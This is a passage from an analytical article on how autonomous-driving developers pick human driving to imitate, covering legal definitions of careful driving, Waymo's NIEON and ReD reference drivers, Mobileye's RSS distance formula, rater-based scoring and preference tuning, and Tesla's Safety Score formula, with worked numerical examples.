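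The draft has ten principles but no numerical target. The principles include following traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control of the car, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, and behaving predictably. The government asked the public what "careful and competent" means and concluded that no clear definition had emerged. People described behaviour, such as smooth driving and awareness of others. The principles also don't cover what to do when they conflict, for example when other drivers expect a car to break a traffic rule.

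The tenth principle comes closest to a rule for choosing data. It covers comparisons with human drivers and the use of "data derived from human drivers" when judging whether a vehicle travels safely. Such data should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. The principle appears to concern evidence for a safety case, and it is unclear whether it also applies to training data. A developer who applied it to training would struggle to find suitable clips, because outside cameras do not show whether a driver was tired or looking at a phone, and few drivers follow every traffic rule, as the counts at stop signs show.

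According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more practical definition, in which a careful and competent driver is somebody good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This leaves the details to people who already judge driving professionally. A developer could use the definition to recruit demonstrators, but not to find them in a fleet log.

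International law is also becoming less specific. In June 2026 UNECE adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which the British government expects to take effect in early 2027. The regulation again requires the safety of a competent and careful human, but it states this standard only as a general concept. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach would be preferred. A manufacturer could then choose its own reference driver if it could justify the choice.

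### Waymo's always attentive driver

The robotaxi company Waymo had a practical reason to build a reference driver. Its earlier study compared its system with human drivers who may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted, and doing better than they did proves little. The study put the system into simulations of real fatal crashes. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its autonomous cars may be superhumanly safe*, the system avoided 82% of the crashes in which it had to respond to another vehicle's mistake.

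Waymo (2022) therefore introduced NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON models when such a driver would respond to a threat and what evasive action they would take. No real driver is always this attentive. In simulations of the fatal crashes, excluding those where the car was hit from behind, NIEON avoided 62.5% and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. An attentive human would therefore have had most of the system's advantage over the people who crashed. This comparison is more demanding than the earlier one, although Waymo designed both the benchmark and the system being tested.

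NIEON covers only the response to a conflict, so it doesn't test drivers who avoid conflicts altogether. In the simulations, it starts with the speed and position that Waymo's car had when the conflict began, so both benefit if the car approached slowly.

Waymo (2026) has since announced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver", developed with the Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about what others will do and then chooses to brake, swerve or both. It can also model a driver who acts early enough to avoid the conflict. The announcement includes no test results. Waymo uses ReD to assess its self-driving system. Because the model runs without human annotation, a developer could in principle also run it on thousands of logged scenes and compare each human driver with it.

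### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye took a different approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which sets limits that a car must not break, without modelling how a human reacts. The best-known limit is the safe following distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole response time and only then brakes, at $b_r$ or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the fourth is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If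 both cars keep to these assumptions, the rear car cannot hit the front one.

Suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 4 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then

$$16.7 + 1 + 43.6 - 17.4 = 43.9 \text{ m}.$$

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance falls to 29.3 m. A driver who keeps a two-second gap, which is 33.3 m at this speed, is too close if the rate is 4 m/s² but far enough back if it is 6. The original UN regulation lets an automated car follow at 26.7 m, which is too close at either rate.

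Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz claim that RSS "separates correct from incorrect", and present it as the answer to imitation's tendency to reproduce common behavior. But RSS can make that separation only after somebody has chosen its four parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) come close to conceding this in a later post, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. They want a self-driving company to eliminate "unreasonable risk" and to be transparent about where it draws the boundary, and they count defining that boundary rigorously among the difficult parts.

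The claim is also too broad. Their first example of incorrect driving is the rolling stop, but a car that rolls through an empty junction is not too close to anyone, so it doesn't violate the distance formula. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility, but these don't forbid rolling through an empty junction with a clear view either. Mobileye can program its cars to stop at stop signs, but that rule comes from traffic law rather than RSS.

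### Using the standards to choose clips

No published experiment seems to have trained a driving policy on human clips filtered or labelled by any of these standards. Waymo and UNECE use theirs for testing, and Mobileye builds RSS into the car. But we can work out much of what such a filter would do.

Suppose a developer filters the 38 near-crashes, keeping a clip only if the human braked at least as early as the UN's competent driver. With the first UN model, the filter keeps 31 clips, including four in which the model never braked. With the second, it keeps only 10. Both filters implement the same legal phrase, so a developer's claim to have selected "competent and careful" drivers means very little unless the developer names the model. Braking earlier also isn't always better. Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver wouldn't brake at every small sideways movement in the next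 lane, and the second filter favours drivers who do.

RSS is more useful for rejecting clips, since a log with good distance measurements contains nearly all the inputs to the following-distance formula. The filter would have to check who caused a short gap. Otherwise it would reject a driver just after another car cut in, even if that driver responded well.

Such a filter leaves the human drivers' proportions unchanged among the actions that a limit permits. In the earlier merge example, 60 drivers waited and 40 went. If 10 of the 40 left too little room for the car behind, the filter removes them, and the policy waits 67% of the time instead of 60%. The remaining two-to-one ratio reflects only what people happened to do. Perhaps half of those who waited were needlessly timid and held up a queue, but they broke no limit, so the policy copies them too.

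The second UN model goes a little further with a graded score, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a driver is from keeping a defensive distance. With both cars at 60 km/h, the score is 0 beyond about 31 m and 1 below about 18 m. A driver at 26.7 m scores about a third, so a developer could give that clip less weight than one at 30 m. Two merges that both leave more than the defensive distance score the same. Between those two distances, the driver who leaves more room always scores better, even after waiting a minute for it. Because the score ignores waiting time, somebody still has to decide how long a wait the extra room justifies.

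## Selecting drivers and clips by human judgement

People can judge things that these formulas don't, such as whether a driver waited needlessly long at a merge. To choose which driving their systems should imitate, Tesla had people grade clips, and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto had people set a standard for drivers.

### Tesla's graded clips

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) gives the best-known account of Tesla's method. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Isaacson that the company used human driving only when the human had handled the situation well. Labelers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded videos from customers' cars. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained its planning network on videos that showed such driving.

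Musk may only have meant a very good driver. Taken literally, though, the instruction favours comfort and quick progress, because passengers give the star ratings. A cyclist who had to brake for the car can't rate the driver, and few passengers would take off a star for a rolling stop.

It's unclear how much driving people graded. The book gives a total of 10 million frames, which is about 93 hours of video from one camera at 30 frames a second. The headline of CNBC's excerpt, *How Tesla's Autopilot team moved away from a rules-based approach* (2023), refers to more than 10 million clips, which would last about 83,000 hours if each were 30 seconds long. Tesla had 675 labeling staff in Buffalo in February 2023, according to The National (2023), and they could have watched even that much video once in about three working weeks.

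### Li Auto's 3% of owners

Lang Xianpeng, then Li Auto's vice president for smart driving research, described a different method in a 2024 interview, which appears in KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. Li Auto's teams defined a high-quality driver through their own subjective evaluations of how its cars performed. Only 3% of the company's 800,000 owners met the standard, or about 24,000 people. Lang said that even highly skilled drivers fell short if they often did any of the following:

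- accelerated or slowed down sharply
- triggered automatic emergency braking
- steered suddenly

Together with older data, these drivers gave Li Auto millions of clips, each several seconds long.

Lang called the evaluation subjective, but software can count every behaviour on his list, and probably did, since watching one hour of driving per owner would take 400 people a full year. If so, people decided which events count against a driver and how many are too many, but nobody judged the individual events. A Tesla labeler can excuse a hard stop for a child in the road, whereas filtering drivers by their number of hard stops also removes people who handled emergencies well.

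The 3% figure is weak evidence of how the other 97% drive. Li Auto needed enough clips to train a network, and with 800,000 owners it could get them even with a very strict cutoff. A company with 20,000 owners would get only 600 drivers from the same cutoff and would probably relax it.

### Hiring drivers instead

A company can also employ the drivers who provide its demonstrations, as Xiaomi mostly does. The company can then test them before they start, tell them to stop fully at stop signs, and ask them afterwards why they braked.

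Hired drivers cover too few miles to meet many rare situations. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's recent driving logs for rare, difficult scenes. Software found 6,888 miles of candidates, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, or roughly 2,000 miles. One hired driver covering 25,000 miles a year would need about 256 years to drive as many miles as were searched. Li Auto's 24,000 chosen owners would need about ten days if each drove 10,000 miles a year. Hiring therefore makes more sense for ordinary driving than for emergencies.

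### Tesla's review of its own system

Tesla's labelers also review clips of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software driving, which is a different job from grading human drivers. In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former labelers and a former self-driving engineer. Five of the labelers said that the clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One described cars regularly exceeding the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced an aggressive "Mad Max" mode. Another reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

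Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The labelers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, so their account is better evidence of Tesla's priorities than of how often FSD sped overall. It doesn't show that Tesla chose drivers who speed as demonstrators, although a company that tolerates speeding in its product has little reason to remove it from the training data.

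Publicity also influenced what the staff worked on. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Electrek (2024) described a July 2024 Business Insider report in which three current and former workers said that Tesla had a system to prioritise data from the drivers most likely to share their experience online. Staff called these drivers "VIP" users and sometimes put their data in special queues. Workers also described extra attention to Musk's own car, and one former employee said the practice "felt dishonest".

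If the training set includes the prioritised clips, the policy gets more practice on the roads that influencers film. Even their unedited videos then make the system look better than it is elsewhere.

InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* recounts another Business Insider report, based on accounts from 17 current and former workers. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs in their labeling work. One former worker, quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*, said this was because Tesla wanted the car to drive like a human instead of a robot following rules. That puts common practice above the law, the opposite of what Tesla did with stop signs after regulators intervened. The instruction can shape the car's driving without anyone grading a driver, since a network that never learns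 what a sign means can't learn to obey it.

### Turning ratings into a training signal

An absolute grade is the easiest rating to use, because a developer can keep every clip at or above a cutoff or give better clips more weight. But raters use scales differently. Suppose two raters rank clips identically, and one always grades a point lower than the other. If the cutoff is 8, a clip that the lenient rater would give an 8 is kept only if that rater grades it.

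Pairwise comparison avoids this problem. The rater watches two trajectories for the same situation and picks the better one, and a strict rater's missing point cancels out because both trajectories lose it. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the standard method for turning such choices into a reward, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_A) - R(\tau_B)\big)$$

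Here $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the trajectories, $R$ is the reward that a network learns to assign, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers A. If raters prefer A in 75% of comparisons, A's reward is higher by $\ln 3$, about 1.1. Only the difference in reward affects this probability, so two terrible trajectories can produce the same preference data as two excellent ones.

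Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward network and trains the policy on the pairs. For each pair it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right),$$

where $\tau_w$ is the preferred trajectory, $\tau_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before tuning, and $\beta$ a number that the developer sets. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. This is the same form as weighted behaviour cloning, with the old policy in place of the human drivers and $e^{R/\beta}$ as the weight.

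Suppose a policy waits at 60% of merges, and raters prefer waiting in 75% of comparisons. The tuned policy waits at 82% of merges with $\beta = 1$ and at 99.999% with $\beta = 0.1$. The raters gave the same answers in both cases, so the developer's choice of $\beta$ largely decides how often the car waits.

Ordinary drivers also express a judgement when they take over from the system. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example and trains the policy to imitate normal automated driving and the human driving that follows a takeover. It doesn't pair the human's action with the plan the human interrupted, because the car never finished that plan and its outcome is unknown. Takeovers cost nothing to collect, but some drivers take over out of impatience.

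### Waymo's rater scores

A third kind of rating scores several possible trajectories for one situation. Waymo's public dataset, WOD-E2E, is the most detailed example. It contains 4,021 driving segments, and Xu, Lin and colleagues published ratings for the 479 segments in its validation set. The ratings for the test set are secret.

A rater first finds the moment in the segment when the car has to make an important decision. An existing model then generates up to 64 possible trajectories, and software narrows them to a varied group, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be appropriate, and scores each from 0 to 10. Every trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses two for being unsafe, breaking the law or reacting too late, and one for braking unnecessarily or being inefficient. Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

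These deductions put safety and convenience on the same scale. Under the written rules, a trajectory whose only fault is a near miss scores 8, the same as a safe one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Xu, Lin and colleagues also call 6 the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so a trajectory can break the safety rule and still pass. Raters may avoid this in practice, since most dangerous trajectories have more than one fault.

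The Rater Feedback Score then grades a planner by how close its output comes to the rated trajectories after three and five seconds. At 11 m/s or more, the planner gets a trajectory's full rating $s$ if it stays within 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at three seconds, and within 7.2 m and 1.8 m at five. At lower speeds the limits shrink, to half these values at walking pace. Outside them the score falls to

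$$s \times 0.1^{\,k-1},$$

where $k$ is the larger of the two errors divided by its limit. The planner receives the best score that any of the three trajectories gives it, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4.

If a car has stopped ahead, a rater might give 10 to smooth braking, 5 to a late swerve and 1 to barely braking.

| What the planner does | Score |
|---|---|
| Brakes smoothly, close to the trajectory rated 10 | 10 |
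| Brakes smoothly, but is 6 m behind that trajectory at 3 s and 9 m behind at 5 s | 4.4 |
| Swerves late, as in the trajectory rated 5 | 5 |
| Barely brakes, as in the trajectory rated 1 | 4 |
| Makes a good early lane change that no rater scored | 4 |

Braking a little too early therefore scores worse than the late swerve, and a good manoeuvre that nobody rated scores the same as barely braking. Both problems come from having only three rated trajectories. Software can score many more. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), for example, trains a planner to choose among 64 candidates, using six component scores from a rule-based evaluator in place of raters' judgement.

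The Rater Feedback Score measures something other than closeness to the recorded drive. The two were only mildly correlated across 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard. One system, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded trajectories, but its Rater Feedback Score was well below most others.

Poutine, the highest-scoring system that Xu, Lin and colleagues discuss, reached 7.986. Its developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, whose reward was closeness to the recorded trajectory, reached 7.556. Xu, Lin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the metric. That is plausible, but the systems also differed in training data and in how they reasoned about scenes. A planner trained on a metric should do well on it anyway, and would also learn its quirks, such as the penalty for unrated manoeuvres.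 Progress since then looks slow, because a table of the ten best published methods in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still includes scores of 7.84 and 7.856.

### A planner tuned to be aggressive

Besides choosing its smoothest drivers, Li Auto has helped tune a planner to drive more aggressively. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), several of whom are Li Auto researchers, describe the method, TrajHF, in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

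They first tried to find suitable scenes by hand, but this was too slow. They then sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to learn where style matters, such as when overtaking in the opposite lane. They used rules to pick out the key frames, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, compared with 487,812 clips in the largest pretraining set.

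For each training scene, the planner generates eight trajectories. The closer a trajectory is to the aggressive human's path, the higher its reward, and training makes the trajectories with above-average rewards more likely. A small behaviour cloning term keeps the planner close to its original behaviour. No rater compares the planner's outputs during training, so the reward is still a form of imitation, despite the paper's title. Human judgement was used mainly to choose the clips.

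Five professional annotators then compared the tuned planner with the original on 199 scenes, without knowing which was which. They judged the tuned planner at least as good at matching the aggressive style in 75% of cases. A planner tuned by ordinary supervised learning on the same clips scored 65%. These scores count ties as successes, so even a planner identical to the original could score 100%. Li and colleagues also picked scenes where the original planner had departed most from the desired style, which makes improvement easier to find.

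Reinforcement learning preserved normal driving better than supervised tuning did. On ordinary test clips, the average distance from the human trajectory fell from 1.04 to 0.91 after reinforcement learning but rose to 1.23 after supervised tuning. The planner's trajectories also became less varied.

It is less clear whether the aggressive planner is safe. Li and colleagues cite a score of 93.95 on the NAVSIM benchmark, but that score is for a version they did not pretrain on Li Auto's data. For the aggressive planner, they report distances, variety and style, but no collision rate. In one of their examples, it moves into the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users whom the original planner would have followed. The annotators judged which trajectory better fitted the requested style, so they could prefer this one without thinking it wise.

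### Preferences without human raters

Other planners use DPO with preferences that people did not supply. *DriveDPO* (2025) builds its preference pairs from a safety score and the distance to the human's trajectory. The rejected trajectory can be unsafe but very similar to the human's, which teaches the planner that resembling human driving does not make a trajectory safe. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines preferences with absolute scores, because predicted scores can be noisy and do not directly model which trajectory is better. Its scores also come from rules.

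*VL-DPO*, by Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Waymo, replaces human raters with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The model receives camera images, a top-down view of 12 trajectories from a pretrained planner, the car's speed and the route instruction. It reasons about hazards, then picks one trajectory. Pairing this choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 preferences for tuning the planner with direct preference optimization (DPO). This tuning raised the Rater Feedback Score by 11.94% over the pretrained planner. The tuned planner also beat one tuned to imitate the human raters' top choice.

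The test used human ratings, so the gain is decent evidence that the model's choices resemble those of Waymo's raters. But the pairs contain less information than scores, because the second-best trajectory is marked as rejected just like one that hits a pedestrian, even if a person would have struggled to tell it from the best.

### How often raters agree

There is little evidence on whether two people would choose the same clips. Xu, Lin and colleagues report no agreement rate for Waymo's raters. Li and colleagues averaged five annotators' judgements without reporting how often the annotators disagreed, and they list subjective and inconsistent annotation as a limitation of their method.

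The nearest figure comes from *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for identifying driving styles. An auditor watched 240 one-minute windows of driving and judged whether software had correctly assigned labels such as "hard braking". The auditor agreed with 93% of the labels overall, including 100% of those for slowing before a curve and 84% of those for keeping a large gap. These percentages exclude cases where the auditor was unsure. Counting those as disagreements lowers the overall figure to 88% and the figure for large gaps to 70%. Two people judging whether a merge was *good* would probably agree less often, since that is a vaguer question than whether a driver braked hard.

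Some datasets also remove the hard cases. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests automated judges on pairs of trajectories that GPT-4 labelled and people verified. It excludes pairs without a clear preference, which leaves 862. A judge that does well on these may still be unreliable on the close calls that developers most need to settle.

Even a fairly accurate rater can fill a training set with bad clips if the standard is strict. Suppose only 3% of clips are good enough and a rater judges 93% of clips correctly, whether good or bad. The rater correctly approves 2.8% of all clips and mistakenly approves 6.8%, so 71% of the approved clips are not good enough. Requiring a second, independent rater to approve each clip cuts that share to about 15%. This is less of a problem for Li Auto's method because it can assess a driver over many hours. Adding raters reduces mistakes, but it doesn't resolve disagreements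 about what good driving is, such as when half the raters think a firm merge is good and half think it is rude.

### What a rater cannot see

A clip a few seconds long rarely shows why the driver was in a hurry. According to Jalopnik, Tesla's labelers could also get clips from several countries in one batch and had to remember which traffic rules applied.

Waymo's raters get much more information, including a map and labels for every nearby road user. They can also play the recording forward to see how each possible trajectory would have interacted with what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it also gives them knowledge the driver didn't have. For example, passing a parked van at speed looks efficient if the recording shows that no child stepped out from behind it.

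The recording also shows the wrong future for most of the trajectories, because the other road users were reacting to what the car actually did. Suppose the car waited at a merge and the driver behind the gap kept going at 60 km/h. If a rater now tests a trajectory that merges into the gap, the other car still drives as recorded and may hit the merging car. A real driver might have slowed slightly to let the car in. The rater has to guess how the driver would have reacted, and a cautious guess makes waiting look better than it was.

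## Telematics safety scores as a filter for drivers

Car insurers rate drivers with a *telematics safety score*, which is cheaper than paying people to watch clips. Software computes the score from events the car records, such as hard braking, to predict how likely the driver is to crash or make a claim. A developer with these scores for a whole fleet could train only on the drivers who score highest.

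### Why crash records are not enough

Crashes are too rare to sort drivers well, though they seem like a more direct measure. Suppose 10% of drivers average 0.06 crashes a year and the rest average 0.02. If a developer with 100,000 drivers keeps only those who didn't crash last year, it removes about 600 of the 10,000 worse drivers and 1,800 of the 90,000 better ones. The worse group's share falls only from 10% to about 9.6%. Requiring ten crash-free years would still leave that share at 6.9%.

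Asking drivers about their driving history doesn't help much either. *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009) used data from the 100-Car Study, which recorded a year of everyday driving in instrumented American cars. The crashes and violations that drivers reported from the previous five years did not distinguish the safest drivers from the least safe. Klauer and colleagues suggest that some drivers forgot or lied, and that older drivers may have changed their habits since.

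Scores therefore rely on events that are much more common than crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) used data from Google's Android Auto and found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes.

### How Tesla calculates its score

Tesla publishes its whole formula. Tesla's *Safety Score* page describes the current version, 3.0, which first predicts how many collisions a driver would have in a million miles of driving without FSD. Tesla calls this the predicted collision frequency, or PCF:

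$$\text{PCF} = 0.3278 \times 1.2590^{B} \times 1.0078^{T} \times 1.0019^{F} \times 1.1810^{D} \times 1.0301^{N} \times 1.0398^{S} \times 1.0110^{U}$$

Each exponent is one of seven inputs. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines them for version 2.2. Version 3.0 uses the same seven, although Tesla has since adjusted the weights for different hours of the night. The last column of the table below shows the most each input can multiply the prediction by, if the version 2.2 caps still apply.

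| Input | What Tesla measures | Cap | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*, hard braking | Time slowing at more than 0.3 g, as a percentage of time slowing at more than 0.1 g | 5.2% | 3.31 |
| *T*, aggressive turning | Time with sideways acceleration above 0.4 g, as a percentage of time above 0.2 g | 13.2% | 1.11 |
| *F*, unsafe following | Time less than 1 second behind the car ahead, as a percentage of time less than 3 seconds behind, at 50 mph or more | 63.2% | 1.13 |
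| *D*, forced disengagement | 1 if the car shut off its self-driving system after three warnings to the driver, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.18 |
| *N*, late-night driving | Percentage of driving time between 11 pm and 4 am, with later hours counting more | 14.2% | 1.52 |
| *S*, excessive speeding | Percentage of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than a nearby car ahead | 10% | 1.48 |
| *U*, unbuckled driving | Percentage of time above 10 mph without a seat belt | 31.7% | 1.41 |

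A car that slows at 0.3 g loses 6.7 mph every second. Tesla then converts the prediction into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Score} = 118.83 - 57.44 \times \text{PCF}$$

A driver with zero for every input scores 100, which corresponds to 0.33 predicted collisions per million miles, and the score reaches zero at 2.07 predicted collisions per million miles. Tesla calculates a score for each day and averages up to 30 daily scores, weighted by miles.

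Take a driver who spends 2% of braking time above 0.3 g and 3% of turning time above 0.4 g, with 20% for unsafe following, 1% for late-night driving and 2% for speeding. The driver always wears a seat belt and has no forced disengagements. The prediction is

$$0.3278 \times 1.585 \times 1.023 \times 1.039 \times 1.030 \times 1.081 = 0.615,$$

and the score is 83.5. Without the hard braking it would be 96.5, so hard braking accounts for 13 of the 16.5 points that the driver lost. The usefulness of the score therefore depends heavily on whether hard braking is a good sign of a bad driver.

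### How well hard braking predicts crashes

In the 100-Car Study, hard braking was a fairly good sign of an unsafe driver. Klauer and colleagues grouped the drivers by their rate of at-fault crashes and near-crashes. The 39 safest averaged 63 per million miles, and the 15 least safe averaged 2,113. In ordinary driving, braking harder than 0.3 g, sharp turns and swerves were all significantly more frequent in the least safe group than in the safest. Hard acceleration was less informative. The safest drivers made 8,050 accelerations of 0.4 to 0.49 g per million miles and the least safe made 6,762, but the difference was not significant.

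The result for braking is partly circular. The study recorded 761 near-crashes but only 69 crashes, and a National Academies Press report gives braking above 0.5 g as an example of what makes an event a near-crash. Drivers who often brake that hard will therefore tend to have more near-crashes by definition.

The same problem affects *Do elevated gravitational force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes*, which followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. The correlation between their rate of harsh manoeuvres and their rate of crashes and near-crashes was 0.60, so one rate explains about 36% of the variation in the other. But Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* reports that the teenagers had 37 crashes and 242 near-crashes, so the study mostly tested whether harsh manoeuvres predict near-crashes.

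In *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by predicting only crashes that reviewers had confirmed on video. They used data from SHRP 2, the American project that also supplied the Federal Highway Administration's stop-sign data. Of their 3,440 drivers, 810 had at least one crash, although many of these crashes were minor.

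One study compared two models that predict which drivers crash. The first used questionnaires, tests and hours of driving, and the second added rates of hard braking, acceleration and turning. A model's AUC is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random driver who crashed than to a random driver who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.742 for the first model and 0.752 for the second.

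That is a very small gain. Hard braking had the largest coefficient in the combined model, so it is informative, but it seems to overlap with the other variables. A developer who knows nothing about the drivers' age, sleep or personality would probably gain more from braking data than this comparison suggests.

We can use their figures to estimate the effect of filtering out risky drivers. Mao and colleagues tuned one version of the model to find the riskiest 20% of drivers. It picked 688, of whom 367 had crashed. Removing all 688 would leave 2,752 drivers, and the share who had crashed would fall from 23.5% to 16.1%. With the model that excludes driving events, the share would fall to 16.9%. The 16.1% is probably optimistic, because Mao and colleagues chose the thresholds for hard braking and turning to maximise the number of correct picks.

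Choosing drivers to imitate is also a different task from finding the riskiest ones. Li Auto selected the best 3% of its owners to imitate. A model that can identify people who often brake hard may still be unable to rank the many drivers who rarely do.

There is also no agreed definition of hard braking. Mao and colleagues found that 0.48 g was the best threshold for finding the riskiest 20% of drivers, and 0.70 g for the riskiest 10%. They warn that events at low thresholds may be mostly normal driving, such as stopping at traffic lights. Tesla's threshold of 0.3 g is the lowest they tested, but Tesla measures a share of braking time instead of counting events, so its best threshold could differ.

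None of these studies used insurance claims, and Tesla's explanation of its formula includes no measure of how accurately it predicts collisions.

### Where, when and how much people drive

A driver's score also depends on things other than skill. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* lists mileage, road type, risky hours and unfamiliar routes among the factors that affect crash risk.

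Hard braking depends heavily on road type, which is why researchers also use it to find dangerous roads. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) matched 3.4 million harsh events to 24,673 road segments in Milan. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, where hard braking correlated strongly with rear-end crashes, especially when it happened more than 400 feet before the stop line.

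Li and colleagues studied about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia and found that segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after they adjusted for road type, lanes and ramps. If their model uses natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. At one merge between two California freeways, the rate of hard braking was more than 70 times the state's freeway average. Somebody who commutes through that merge will brake hard more often than an equally good driver who doesn't.

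The difference between local roads and controlled-access highways affects far more drivers. In California, Li and colleagues recorded about 0.03 hard brakes per mile on local roads and 0.003 on controlled-access highways. Suppose two people brake hard at these rates, but one does 80% of their miles on local roads and the other does 20%, with the rest on highways. The first would brake hard about three times as often per mile, even though they drive identically on each type of road.

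| | Hard brakes per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|
| Mostly local roads | 24.6 |
| Mostly highways | 8.4 |

A city driver brakes hard almost three times as often per mile as a highway driver, so a developer who keeps the drivers with the fewest hard brakes per mile will fill the training set with highway driving. The hard-braking rate also exaggerates the city driver's risk, since local roads had only about 1.5 times as many crashes per mile as controlled-access highways.

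Tesla's formula reduces the problem by dividing hard braking by all braking, because city drivers also do more gentle braking. A developer could go further and divide the number of times each driver brakes hard by the number expected of an average driver on the same roads. The two drivers in the example would then get equal scores.

Klauer and colleagues found that all groups of drivers were more willing to take risks in moderately heavy traffic than on nearly empty roads. Adjusting for only one factor at a time can be misleading. A National Academies Press report for SHRP 2 tested models that left out the driver, the surroundings or details of the event, and each omission substantially changed the remaining estimates.

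Tesla lowers a driver's safety score for driving late at night. If the cap from version 2.2 still applies, a nurse who drives perfectly but does half of her driving at 3:30 am scores 90. The penalty is reasonable for an insurer if she is more likely to crash. But working nights doesn't make her driving worse to imitate, and a developer with a cutoff of 95 would discard it along with much of the fleet's other night driving.

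Tesla's Safety Score determines the monthly premiums for the company's own insurance, except in California, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla updates Safety Score to Version 2.1, adjusts Late-Night Driving metric*. After customers complained about paying more, Tesla moved the start of late-night driving in the score from 10 pm to 11 pm. A developer who filtered drivers by the score would then have accepted more people who drive at 10:30 pm, even if their driving had not changed.

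Mileage is easier to account for. In the model by Mao and colleagues, the hours a person drove during the study were almost as strong a predictor as hard braking, presumably because more driving gives more chances to crash. Tesla mostly avoids this problem by using percentages of driving time instead of totals, but percentages from a day with little driving are unreliable.

Tesla's score is assigned to a car, so everyone who drives that car affects it. *Crash and Risky Driving Involvement Among Novice Adolescent Drivers and Their Parents* (Simons-Morton, Ouimet and colleagues, 2011) recorded 279 crashes or near-crashes among 42 newly licensed teenagers, but only 34 among their parents. If a teenager and a parent share a Tesla, a filter based on the score keeps or drops them together.

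A driver's risk can also change. In *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers*, Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2013) found that the rate for moderate-risk teenagers fell from 8.8 crashes and near-crashes per 10,000 km in the first quarter to 0.8 in the fourth, then rose to 3.2 in the fifth. The rates for high-risk and low-risk teenagers stayed about the same. A developer therefore has to recalculate drivers' scores regularly.

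### Safe drivers and good demonstrations

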